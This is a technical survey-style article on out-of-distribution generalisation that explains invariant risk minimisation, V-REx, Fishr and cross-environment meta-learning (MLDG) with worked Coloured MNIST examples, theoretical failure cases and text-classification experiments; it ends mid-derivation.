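# Meta-learning invariant predictors across environments for out-of-distribution generalisation

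## Environments, spurious correlation and the aim of a stable predictor

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to stay accurate on data that differ systematically from its training data. In domain generalisation, a common version of the problem, the training data come from several sources, such as different hospitals or cameras, and the model has to work on a source not used in training. Meta-learning methods train a model to reduce the error it would have after some further training. Researchers have used them for domain generalisation since 2017, typically by making a trial update to the model on one source and testing the updated model on another. They want a model that relies on cues that hold in every source and ignores those that hold only in some.

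### Coloured MNIST

The standard toy problem is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built in *Invariant Risk Minimization* from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They first label each image 0 if its digit is 0 to 4 and 1 if its digit is 5 to 9, then flip the label with probability 0.25. They then colour the image according to its final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in a second, and 0.9 in the test set.

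Label noise limits a classifier that identifies every shape correctly and ignores colour to 75% accuracy in all three sets. One that uses only colour reaches 80% and 90% accuracy in the two training sets but only 10% at test.

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): pool the training data and choose the parameters with the lowest average loss, the loss being a number that grows as a prediction departs from the label. In the pooled data colour gives the right label for 85% of images and shape for 75%. A classifier can of course use both cues, but this turns out not to rescue shape. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, worked out the exact answer for a stripped-down version in which two bits replace the image. The shape bit is +1 for a high digit and −1 for a low one, the colour bit is +1 for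 red and −1 for green, and the label is +1 or −1. With a loss of half the squared error, ERM arrives at roughly

f = 0.29 × shape + 0.60 × colour.

The sign of f is always the sign of the colour bit. This is correct given the training data, because when the two cues disagree, the label matches colour about 65% of the time. At test, the same rule is wrong 90% of the time, and its loss rises from about 0.22 in training to 0.985. Predicting zero for every image would give a loss of 0.5. The best rule that uses only shape, f = 0.5 × shape, has a loss of 0.375 in both training and test.

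Neural networks trained on the images behave much like the two-bit model. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% accuracy for ERM on the training sets and 17.1% at test. On greyscale copies of the images, where ERM could not use colour, it reached 73.0% at test. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2021) reports ERM accuracies of 88.6%, 79.7% and 16.4% on fresh images from the three colour settings, close to the 90%, 80% and 10% that a rule using only colour would get. Because the third figure is a few points above 10%, the networks must not follow colour on some images.

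Reweighting the two training sets does not help, because in any mixture of them colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time, which is still more than 75%. Minimising the loss on the worse of the two sets fails for the same reason. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution to that problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training losses.

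### What makes a predictor invariant

Each of the three sets is an environment, a data source with its own joint distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The risk of a classifier f in environment e is its expected loss, Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from that environment. ERM minimises the average risk over the training environments. Out-of-distribution generalisation aims instead to minimise the largest risk over a whole family of environments, most of which are not in the training data.

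Pooling the training environments discards useful information. If the two labels are equally common, the probability that an image has label 1 is as follows.

| What the classifier sees | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 10% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High digit, colour ignored | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Red, shape ignored | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| High digit in red | 92% | 96% | 25% |
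| High digit in green | 43% | 25% | 96% |

Shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. Colour is called a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between environments. The word "spurious" can mislead, since colour does carry real information about the label within each environment, but that information does not transfer to the others. The last two rows show that using colour alongside shape does not solve this problem, because the best way to use the two together also changes between environments.

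An invariant predictor consists of a representation, which turns the input into features, and a single classifier that works on those features and must be optimal in every environment. For squared loss and the usual classification loss, this amounts to the test in the table: wherever the same value of the representation occurs in two environments, the expected label given that value must be the same in both. A representation that keeps only shape passes, but so does one that discards everything, and the resulting predictor gives every image the same useless answer, so a predictor must be accurate as well as invariant. Kamath and colleagues show that in the two-bit problem these are the only two invariant predictors over the full range of colour settings. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training objective for finding the most accurate predictor that meets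 the requirement in the training environments.

Colour can be identified as unstable only because it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. This gap is small, and both figures are far from the 10% in the test set, but with unlimited data any gap is enough. If colour had been right 85% of the time in both training sets, it would have appeared invariant. Shuffling data from different environments also hides such differences. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would look alike, which discarded the information about what is stable from one writer to the next.

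### Why causal relations should persist

The usual reason to expect that a relation which held in two environments will hold in a third comes from causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the observation that a variable's distribution, conditional on all its direct causes, does not change when someone intervenes on other parts of the system. Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this to find causes. It tests whether each subset of the measured variables predicts the target in the same way in all environments, and accepts as causes the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

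In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ is random noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. So X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Regressing on both variables gives X₁ the coefficient 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the coefficient σ²/(σ² + 1). If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the coefficient of X₂ is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, while that of X₁ is only 0.09 and 0.05. The regression relies mostly on X₂ because X₂ predicts Y with less noise, but an intervention that set X₂ to a million would make its predictions absurd. Coloured MNIST has the same structure, with the digit causing the label and the label causing the colour.

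The argument needs several assumptions, which Peters and colleagues state explicitly. Differences between environments must not act directly on the target. If one hospital adopts a new criterion for a diagnosis, for example, the relation between symptoms and diagnosis changes and there may be no invariant relation left to find. No hidden variable may influence both the target and its predictors, at least in the main version of the method. The noise in the target must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the causes. The set of causes must also be complete, since a subset of them need not predict invariantly. Even when these assumptions hold, the environments must differ in ways that matter, because if they are identical, a non-causal relation can pass the test as easily as a causal one. However, the method does not require knowing what the interventions were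 or which variables they affected.

This framework is hard to apply to images, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for invariance in a learned representation rather than in a subset of the given variables. They also relax the condition on noise, whose variance may change within a finite range as long as the expected target, given its causes, stays fixed. They still assume that the relation worth learning is the same in every environment while the misleading ones vary.

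Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of misleading cues in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. The label can generate the cue, as it does with colour in Coloured MNIST; a hidden factor can influence both label and cue (confounding); or the way examples enter the dataset can make label and cue occur together (selection bias). They planted all three kinds of cue in three text-classification datasets and trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model. When the cue reversed at test, ERM did worse than an IRM-style method in all nine combinations of cue and dataset, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. Spurious cues also mislead much larger models. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), no large vision-language model tested in mid-2025 scored above 37.9% on a benchmark of errors attributable to such cues.

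### Gradient descent and ordinary MAML

A neural network with parameters θ learns by gradient descent, which reduces its loss L(θ) on some data. The gradient ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training takes a small step the other way, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size, and repeats this many times on successive batches of data. In the two-bit problem, the first step from zero weights raises the colour weight in proportion to 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other, and the shape weight in proportion to 0.5 in both. Both environments therefore increase the colour weight, but by different amounts, and averaging the two gradients hides this difference.

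Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) nests one gradient step inside another. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced it for few-shot learning, in which a model must learn a new task, such as recognising an unfamiliar type of object, from a handful of labelled examples. For each training task i, MAML uses K labelled examples to make a trial update, θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ). It then measures the loss of θ′ᵢ on fresh examples from the same task, sums these losses over a batch of tasks, and changes the original θ to reduce the sum: θ ← θ − β∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ), where α and β are step sizes. Because θ′ᵢ depends on a gradient, the outer step involves second derivatives. Training produces a starting point θ that need not do well on any task as it stands, provided that it does well after one or a few steps on K examples from that task.

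If this procedure were run on Coloured MNIST with environments in place of tasks, the trial update and the score would come from the same environment, so a starting point that quickly adapted to the strength of the colour cue in each environment would score well. Such a starting point might even be useful at test time if a few labelled test images were available, since they would reveal that the colours had swapped. But Khoee, Yu and Feldt (2024) stress in their survey, *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning*, that in domain generalisation the model gets no examples from the target environment during training, whereas few-shot meta-learning relies on having some. Bae and colleagues therefore look for a θ that generalises without adapting to the test environment. They use the trial update only in training, and take the score from a different environment.

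### Changed correlations and changed appearances

Test data can differ from training data even when every cue keeps the same relationship to the label. PACS, a popular benchmark, contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven object classes, and a typical experiment trains on the first three styles and tests on sketches. A model may fail on the sketches simply because its training data contained no line drawings.

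Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate this kind of change from the Coloured MNIST kind. Take the features that do not determine the label, and let p and q be their distributions in training and at test. Some values z of these features occur in only one of the two; call that set S. Others occur in both but may stand in a different relation to the label; call that set T. Diversity shift is the amount of probability that sits on features without a counterpart:

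D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over S.

Correlation shift measures how far the relation to the label has moved for the features that occur in both:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over T, with the sum over labels y.

In Coloured MNIST, red and green both appear in training and at test, so diversity shift is zero. Correlation shift, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 between the test environment and the training environment where colour is wrong 10% of the time, if colour is treated as the only spurious feature. Ye and colleagues estimated both quantities for this pair using a neural network trained to tell environments apart, and got 0.67 for correlation shift and 0.00 for diversity shift. Diversity shift is close to the older notion of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the distribution of labels given the inputs does not. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes it as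 a generalisation of covariate shift.

Invariance methods naturally target correlation shift, but many of the datasets used to judge them contain little of it. By these estimates, diversity shift dominates in PACS and three other common benchmarks, OfficeHome (everyday objects in different visual styles), Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs from different camera sites) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals). Correlation shift dominates in Coloured MNIST, a modified version of the face dataset CelebA, and NICO, a set of animals and vehicles in varied contexts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully tuned ERM matched the best specialised methods across seven multi-domain datasets. This may be partly because exploiting an unstable cue did little to reduce ERM's accuracy on most of them.

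Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, give a way to check whether relying on spurious features lowers accuracy on a test set. If it does, models that are more accurate on the training distribution should not reliably be more accurate at test. Coloured MNIST easily meets this condition, since the colour rule is ten points more accurate than the shape rule in training and 65 points less accurate at test. On most leading benchmarks the two accuracies rise together, though harmful shifts may still be present. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets and found coherent subsets, some containing more than half the data, on which higher accuracy in training conditions went with lower accuracy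 at test.

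## How IRM-style penalties work and where they fail

IRM turns the definition of an invariant predictor into an optimisation problem. Write the predictor as w∘Φ, where Φ is the representation and w the classifier that works on it. Arjovsky and colleagues state the problem as follows:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: in every training environment e, no classifier on Φ has a lower risk than w.

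The problem has two levels. Checking whether a candidate Φ meets the condition requires finding the best classifier on Φ in each environment, and any change to Φ changes those classifiers. For a neural network, this would mean a full training run inside every training step. IRMv1 is an approximation that needs less computation.

### From the IRM problem to IRMv1

The derivation starts by replacing the condition with a penalty that grows as w departs from the best classifier in an environment. The obvious choice is the squared distance between the two classifiers, but it fails in a simple regression where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let the representation be (X₁, kX₂) and fix w at (1, 0), so that the ideal k is zero. For any other k, however small, the best classifier gives kX₂ a coefficient large enough to cancel the shrinking. The penalty therefore grows without bound as k approaches zero,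 but drops suddenly at zero itself. It also fades away as k becomes very large, which favours the wrong representation.

Arjovsky and colleagues measure the gradient instead. When the loss is convex in w, w is optimal in environment e exactly when the gradient of Rₑ with respect to w is zero. The squared length of that gradient is smooth and can be computed without an inner training run.

There is still a loophole. Multiplying Φ by a small number and dividing w by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient, so training could reduce the penalty without changing the predictor. Fixing w in advance closes the loophole, and it costs nothing, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to w. For linear predictors a single number is enough: a predictor v meets the condition with some linear classifier exactly when v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment, and this is the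 derivative of Rₑ(w·v) with respect to a scalar w at w = 1. So Φ can output the prediction itself, and the objective becomes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

This is IRMv1. Training never changes w. It is used only to measure whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in environment e. Setting λ to zero gives ERM.

The two-bit version of Coloured MNIST shows the penalty at work. Let f = a × shape + b × colour, and let c be the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.8 in the other. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is

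a² + b² − 0.5a − c·b(1 − a).

This expression can be zero for two different values of c only if b(1 − a) = 0. If a were 1, the terms without c would equal 0.5 + b², which is never zero. So b must be zero, and a must be 0 or 0.5. These solutions are the null predictor and f = 0.5 × shape, and the loss term selects the second because that predictor is more accurate.

At the ERM solution, the derivative is +0.042 where colour is wrong 20% of the time and −0.042 where it is wrong 10% of the time, meaning the predictions are slightly too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second. The squared derivatives are tiny, so λ has to exceed about 87 before the objective ranks the shape rule above ERM. Halving the gap between the two correlations, with the same average, would cut the penalty on the ERM solution to a quarter. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution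 Extrapolation* (2025) proves more generally that when the training environments are very similar, the gradient penalty can stay small for a representation built on spurious features and become large only at test.

On Coloured MNIST, IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% at test, compared with 17.1% at test for ERM. However, Arjovsky and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the settings, so these results relied on information from the test environment.

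### V-REx and Fishr

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in the loss itself. Their method, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Var(R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f)),

where m is the number of training environments. The idea comes from robust optimisation, which protects against the worst mixture of the training environments. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights in the mixture, which exaggerate the differences between environments. In the two-bit model this extrapolation is exact. The loss of any predictor at test, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, equals eight times its loss in the 20% environment minus seven times its loss in the 10% environment. For ERM these losses are 0.269 and 0.167, and the result is the test loss of 0.985. A predictor with equal losses in the two training environments keeps that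 loss at test.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compare the gradients of individual examples. For each environment they compute vₑ, the variance of these gradients across examples, separately for every weight, and add the penalty

λ · (1/m) Σₑ ‖vₑ − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the average of the vₑ. To save computation they usually restrict it to the weights of the final layer. Near the end of training, the variance of the gradients approximates the curvature of the loss. If the curvature differs between environments, a small change in the weights can leave the loss almost unchanged in one and raise it sharply in another. Ramé and colleagues also show that the part of the penalty belonging to the final layer's bias term compares the environments' mean squared errors, so Fishr contains a form of V-REx.

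The three penalties are easiest to compare using the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the scalar w. IRMv1 penalises the mean of this derivative in each environment, and Fishr, if applied to w alone, penalises differences in its variance between environments. Each cell below gives the value in the 20% environment, then the 10% environment.

| Predictor in the two-bit model | Loss (V-REx) | Mean derivative (IRMv1) | Variance of derivative (Fishr) |
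|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 0.29 × shape + 0.60 × colour | 0.269, 0.167 | +0.042, −0.042 | 0.18, 0.10 |
| 0.7 × colour | 0.325, 0.185 | +0.07, −0.07 | 0.31, 0.18 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0.375, 0.375 | 0, 0 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Zero for every image | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

All three penalties are zero for the shape rule here, but they give different results when some environments are noisier than others. In the regression example, predicting Y from X₁, its cause, gives a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y from X₂, its effect, gives an error of 1 in both. The V-REx penalty is therefore zero for the spurious predictor and large for the causal one, while the IRMv1 penalty is zero only for the causal one. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, IRM likewise succeeded and V-REx did poorly when the noise in the label varied between environments. Their proof that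 equal losses identify the causes of the target assumes constant noise and, in the linear case, three different interventions on every input variable.

V-REx has the advantage when the mix of inputs also changes between environments. Krueger and colleagues built variants of Coloured MNIST in which the frequencies of the digits or of shades of colour differed, and tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. Under severe imbalance, no setting of IRM beat 50% accuracy. V-REx did so in 2.0% to 23.7% of trials, depending on the variant, which is better but still unreliable. In *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020), Xie, Ye and colleagues later replaced V-REx's variance penalty with its square root and gave a theoretical rule for setting λ.

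### Where IRMv1 departs from IRM

IRMv1 allows the classifier only to rescale the output of Φ, whereas the ideal problem allows any classifier. Kamath and colleagues show that this matters even in the two-bit problem. They make shape more reliable, so that it is wrong 10% of the time instead of 25%, and train on two environments in which colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time. The derivative becomes

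a² + b² − 0.8a − c·b(1 − 1.6a).

Now a = 0.625 removes the term containing c, and b = 0.33 makes the rest zero. So f = 0.625 × shape + 0.33 × colour passes the test in every environment, however reliable colour is. IRMv1 with a very large λ selects this rule because its training loss is lower than the shape rule's. ERM gives colour a weight of only about 0.25.

| Predictor | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 25% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
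|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM, 0.8 × shape | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalty has increased the model's reliance on colour and made its test loss worse than ERM's. Kamath and colleagues show that the same predictor is still selected after adding any number of environments in which colour is wrong less than 28% of the time. The extra solution exists only when shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time, so the original Coloured MNIST, at 25%, does not have it.

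The ideal problem excludes this predictor because no single function of its output can be optimal in both training environments. For a green high digit, the predictor outputs 0.29, but the average label of such images is 0.38 in one environment and 0.50 in the other. The derivative is zero only because errors on these images cancel errors on images where shape and colour agree. The failure therefore affects IRMv1 and any version of IRM with a linear classifier, but not the ideal objective. Kamath and colleagues prove that in the two-bit problem, any two distinct environments are enough for ideal IRM to find the right predictor. V-REx also avoids this failure, because the predictor's losses of 0.15 and 0.17 differ, and requiring equal losses leads back to 0.8 × shape.

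Neural networks trained on coloured digits showed the same problem in a milder form. When the shape cue was more reliable, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM and had about the same test loss. It fell behind more clearly when the network processed the digit and its colour separately. Arjovsky and colleagues had already asked whether some non-invariant predictors might do well on both the loss and a linear penalty, and they suggested penalties for non-linear classifiers as future work.

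### Failures of the ideal objective

A better approximation to IRM would remove that counterexample, but the ideal objective can also fail. In another construction by Kamath and colleagues, each of two features predicts the label in the same way in every environment, and the ideal objective can use only one of them. Each feature is uninformative when it equals zero, and the share of zeros changes between environments for the second feature only. The loss is always 0.47 with the first feature and 0.47 + 0.09θ with the second, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3 depending on the environment. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, whose loss can rise to almost 0.50 elsewhere. The extra loss is small, but it occurs even though IRM has correctly identified every invariant predictor.

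Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a more serious failure. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, and it generates two groups of features. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_c in every environment. The spurious features, dₑ in number, have mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², which both depend on the environment. The classifier sees some function of all the features, and unlimited data from E training environments. When that function is linear, the outcome depends on how E compares with dₑ:

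- If E > dₑ, then, barring special coincidences, every linear representation that meets the IRM condition with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features.
- If E ≤ dₑ, and the means μₑ are linearly independent, some representation uses the spurious features, meets the condition exactly, and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

IRM can fail when a combination of spurious features is stable across the training environments. For example, two uncorrelated spurious features, each with variance 1, might have means of (3, 1) times the label in one training environment and (1, 3) times the label in the other. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum has mean 4 times the label and variance 2 in both environments. The best classifier on the sum is therefore the same in both, and IRM does not penalise it. In a new environment with means of (−3, −1) times the label, that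 classifier is wrong almost every time. In general, each training environment adds one equation that the weights on the spurious features must satisfy, and there are dₑ of these weights. Coloured MNIST has two training environments and one spurious feature, which may be why IRM works there.

This result concerns the ideal, constrained IRM objective. The label has the same distribution given the representation in every training environment, so neither non-linear classifiers nor a perfect optimiser would exclude the bad solution. IRMv1 has the same problem because its penalty is also zero at that solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in every training environment where those features are informative enough.

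Arjovsky and colleagues' own guarantee requires at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied environments for a representation of rank r on d-dimensional inputs. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that this guarantee holds only when both the representation and the classifier are linear. Arjovsky and colleagues called the requirement pessimistic and pointed out that two environments had often been enough in their experiments. Those experiments do not show whether two are enough for photographs or text, where nobody knows how many spurious features there are.

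### A non-linear construction against the penalty

For non-linear data, Rosenfeld and colleagues could not analyse the constrained problem directly, so their theorem covers only the penalised objective, which adds λ times the squared gradient to the loss. IRMv1 is this objective with a scalar classifier.

They construct a representation that behaves differently in two regions. Around each training environment's typical spurious features they draw a ball large enough to hold nearly all of its data. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Outside, it outputs everything, and the classifier on top is the one that ERM would learn. With σₑ² = 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

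p = exp(−dₑ · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε sets the size of the balls. With 100 spurious features and ε = 2, that is about four inputs in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of p, so the predictor looks almost perfectly invariant, and telling it from the real thing could take a number of samples exponential in dₑ. If the spurious features in a new environment lie far from all the balls, the predictor coincides with ERM on nearly every input. If their correlation with the label has also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on more than 97.5% of inputs, less a small correction.

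The penalty in this construction is tiny but not zero, so an exact constraint would generally exclude it, and the theorem does not establish whether the ideal objective fails on non-linear data. Kamath and colleagues add that the theorem relies on environments that barely overlap, which allows the representation to memorise where the training data lie. In Coloured MNIST, by contrast, red and green occur in every environment. This objection limits where the theorem applies, but many real shifts do bring inputs unlike any in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems, linear and non-linear, to V-REx and similar objectives.

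### Sampling noise and optimisation

All these results assume unlimited data. With finite samples, the exact IRM condition is almost impossible to meet, because no useful predictor is exactly optimal in several random samples at once. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which shape predicts the wrong label exactly 25% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they then change the error rates of shape to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour. The best weights on shape alone are 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single weight is optimal in all three environments, and linear IRM returns the null predictor. IRMv1 with a moderate λ can tolerate such differences. But λ must be large enough to remove the spurious feature and small enough not to remove everything else, and the right value depends on the amount of data. *DivIL* (2025) describes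 a related problem, called over-invariance, in which a strong penalty may discard stable features.

Noise also inflates the penalty, because the square of a noisy gradient estimate is too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying gradients from two independent batches. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a study of how language models represent concepts internally, uses a similar method for an IRM baseline, splitting each environment's examples into odd- and even-numbered ones.

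Optimisation is difficult even with exact gradients. If the colour weight stays at zero in the original two-bit problem, the IRMv1 derivative is a² − 0.5a, which is zero at 0 and at 0.5 but not in between. A model that starts near zero with a large λ must cross a region of higher penalty to reach the shape rule, and may never leave the null predictor. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) derives the general form for a small model with one feature. Near zero, the IRMv1 penalty depends on the average squared correlation between feature and label, so it penalises stable features as well as unstable ones. The V-REx penalty depends on the variance of that correlation if the null predictor has the same loss in every environment. A common remedy is to train with a small λ and raise it later. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* does this for both methods, starting with a penalty weight of 1 and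 resetting the optimiser when the weight changes.

Better optimisation might improve some of IRM's poor results, but it has limits. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which an exhaustive search can find the one invariant direction from a modest amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can find it even approximately, assuming that a related sparse-recovery problem is hard. They also find that, for one class of shifts, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of the separation between environments, so halving the separation quadruples the data needed.

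### Recent tests on text

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the goal of invariance more than the penalty, arguing on philosophical grounds that a relation which holds across sources of information has a better claim to truth than one that merely fits the training data. Experiments on text classification have given mixed results on whether the penalties find such relations in practice.

A 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on a software library for classifiers trained on data from several sources, reports that IRM improved little on ERM in that study, and that its performance depended on sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation was. The paper also describes a fix by Ahuja and colleagues, who limit the information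 the representation can keep when the invariant features completely determine the label.

Grunenwald and colleagues describe the same 2021 work more favourably. They report that IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how often a known bias occurred. On this account, IRM's disappointing results come partly from environments that do not expose the bias. In their own study, Grunenwald and colleagues build environments that expose it.

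They used DistilBERT as the frozen language model and compared IRMv1 with ERM. In the experiments where the label generates the cue, they inserted a class-specific word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never at test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels to stop the real content from dominating.

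| Task, with the label generating the cue | ERM at test | IRMv1 at test |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon book reviews, helpful or not | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| AG News, four topics | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| IMDB plot descriptions, thriller or romance | 14.7% | 72.8% |

Across all nine combinations of cue and dataset, IRMv1 lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy on data resembling the training set. This loss is moderate and the benefits are large, but the design favours IRM. The cue is simple, its strength differs clearly between environments, and the frozen language model leaves little room for the memorisation that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ = 100 by comparing accuracies on the shifted data. In that search, ERM beat even the best IRM setting by 0.9 to 3.3 points in all twelve comparisons involving a confounded cue. The main experiments show IRM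 ahead by 6.9 to 45.5 points for the same kind of cue, so its advantage under confounding evidently depends on the exact settings.

They then tested IRMv1 on a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in online biographies. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the gender more typical of their profession, while nobody in the test environment did. IRMv1 improved accuracy on every pair and raised the average from 43.4% to 78.8%. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text gives fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing. The correlation was real, but the researchers again set its strength in each environment, and they flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender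 competitive with the biographies' content as a predictor.

It was harder to stop a classifier relying on actors' names in film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman, usually in positive reviews, or Adam Sandler, usually in negative ones. The name matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. With λ = 100, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%, and overall test accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy rose slightly, to 74.5%, but the model remained much more sensitive to the names than with λ = 100. The stronger penalty also overcorrected on positive reviews, where inserting the name associated with negative sentiment made the classifier more accurate.

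## Updating on one environment and scoring on another

The penalties in IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr compare environments at the model's current parameters. Cross-environment meta-learning instead makes a trial update on some environments and scores the updated model on another. If the update relied on a cue found only in the environments it was computed on, it should help little on the other one and may make performance worse.

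### The MLDG algorithm

Li, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generalize*, introduced meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which they had released as a preprint in 2017. Each training iteration has four stages:

1. Split the training environments at random into two groups. With three environments, two might go into the first group and one into the second.
2. Compute the average loss F(θ) on the first group and take an inner step, θ′ = θ − α∇F(θ).
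3. Compute the meta-loss G(θ′), which is the loss of the updated model on the second group.
4. Discard θ′, and change the original θ by gradient descent on F(θ) + βG(θ′).

Written out in full, the objective is to minimise

F(θ) + β · G(θ − α∇F(θ)),

where α is the size of the inner step and β the weight of the meta-loss. The second group stands in for an environment the model has never seen. The split changes at every iteration, so over time every environment plays both parts.

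MAML scores only the updated model. MLDG also keeps F(θ) in the objective because θ itself is used after training, so it has to work without further updates.

### What the inner step adds to the loss

A Taylor expansion shows how this objective differs from ordinary training. For a small change d in the parameters, G(θ + d) is approximately G(θ) + ∇G(θ)·d. The inner step makes the change d = −α∇F(θ), so

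G(θ′) ≈ G(θ) − α ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ),

and the whole objective becomes

F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ ∇F(θ)·∇G(θ).

The first two terms correspond to ordinary training on both groups. The third favours parameters at which the two groups' gradients have a large inner product, meaning that a small gradient step on one group's loss also lowers the other's. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training lacks this term and can make progress by fitting whichever environment is easiest. MLDG should instead favour updates that lower all the losses together.

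In the two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, suppose both weights start at zero, the inner step uses the environment where colour is wrong 20% of the time, and the loss is measured in the one where it is wrong 10% of the time. The gradients in the two environments, written as (shape, colour), are (−0.5, −0.6) and (−0.5, −0.8), and their inner product is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73. With α = 0.1, the expansion predicts that the loss in the second environment will fall from 0.5 to 0.427, while the true value is 0.431. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) includes the next term of the expansion, the curvature of G along the inner step, which accounts for the 0.004 difference.

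At the ERM solution, the two environments' gradients are about (−0.03, +0.09) and (+0.03, −0.09). They are exactly opposite because ERM stops where the average gradient is zero. Their inner product is therefore negative, at −0.008, and a small inner step on either environment raises the loss on the other. This happens at the ERM solution of any problem with two equally weighted environments, unless both gradients are zero. The third term can thus still move the parameters where ordinary training stops.

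The inner product of two gradients can grow because they point in more similar directions or because they get longer. Li and colleagues tried a variant that divides by the lengths, leaving only the cosine of the angle. Another variant penalises the squared length of the held-out group's gradient after the inner step, on the reasoning that a model trained on the first group should need no further change for the second.

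### The cost of second derivatives

As in MAML, the gradient of the meta-loss involves second derivatives. The chain rule gives

∇[G(θ′)] = (I − αH_F) ∇G(θ′),

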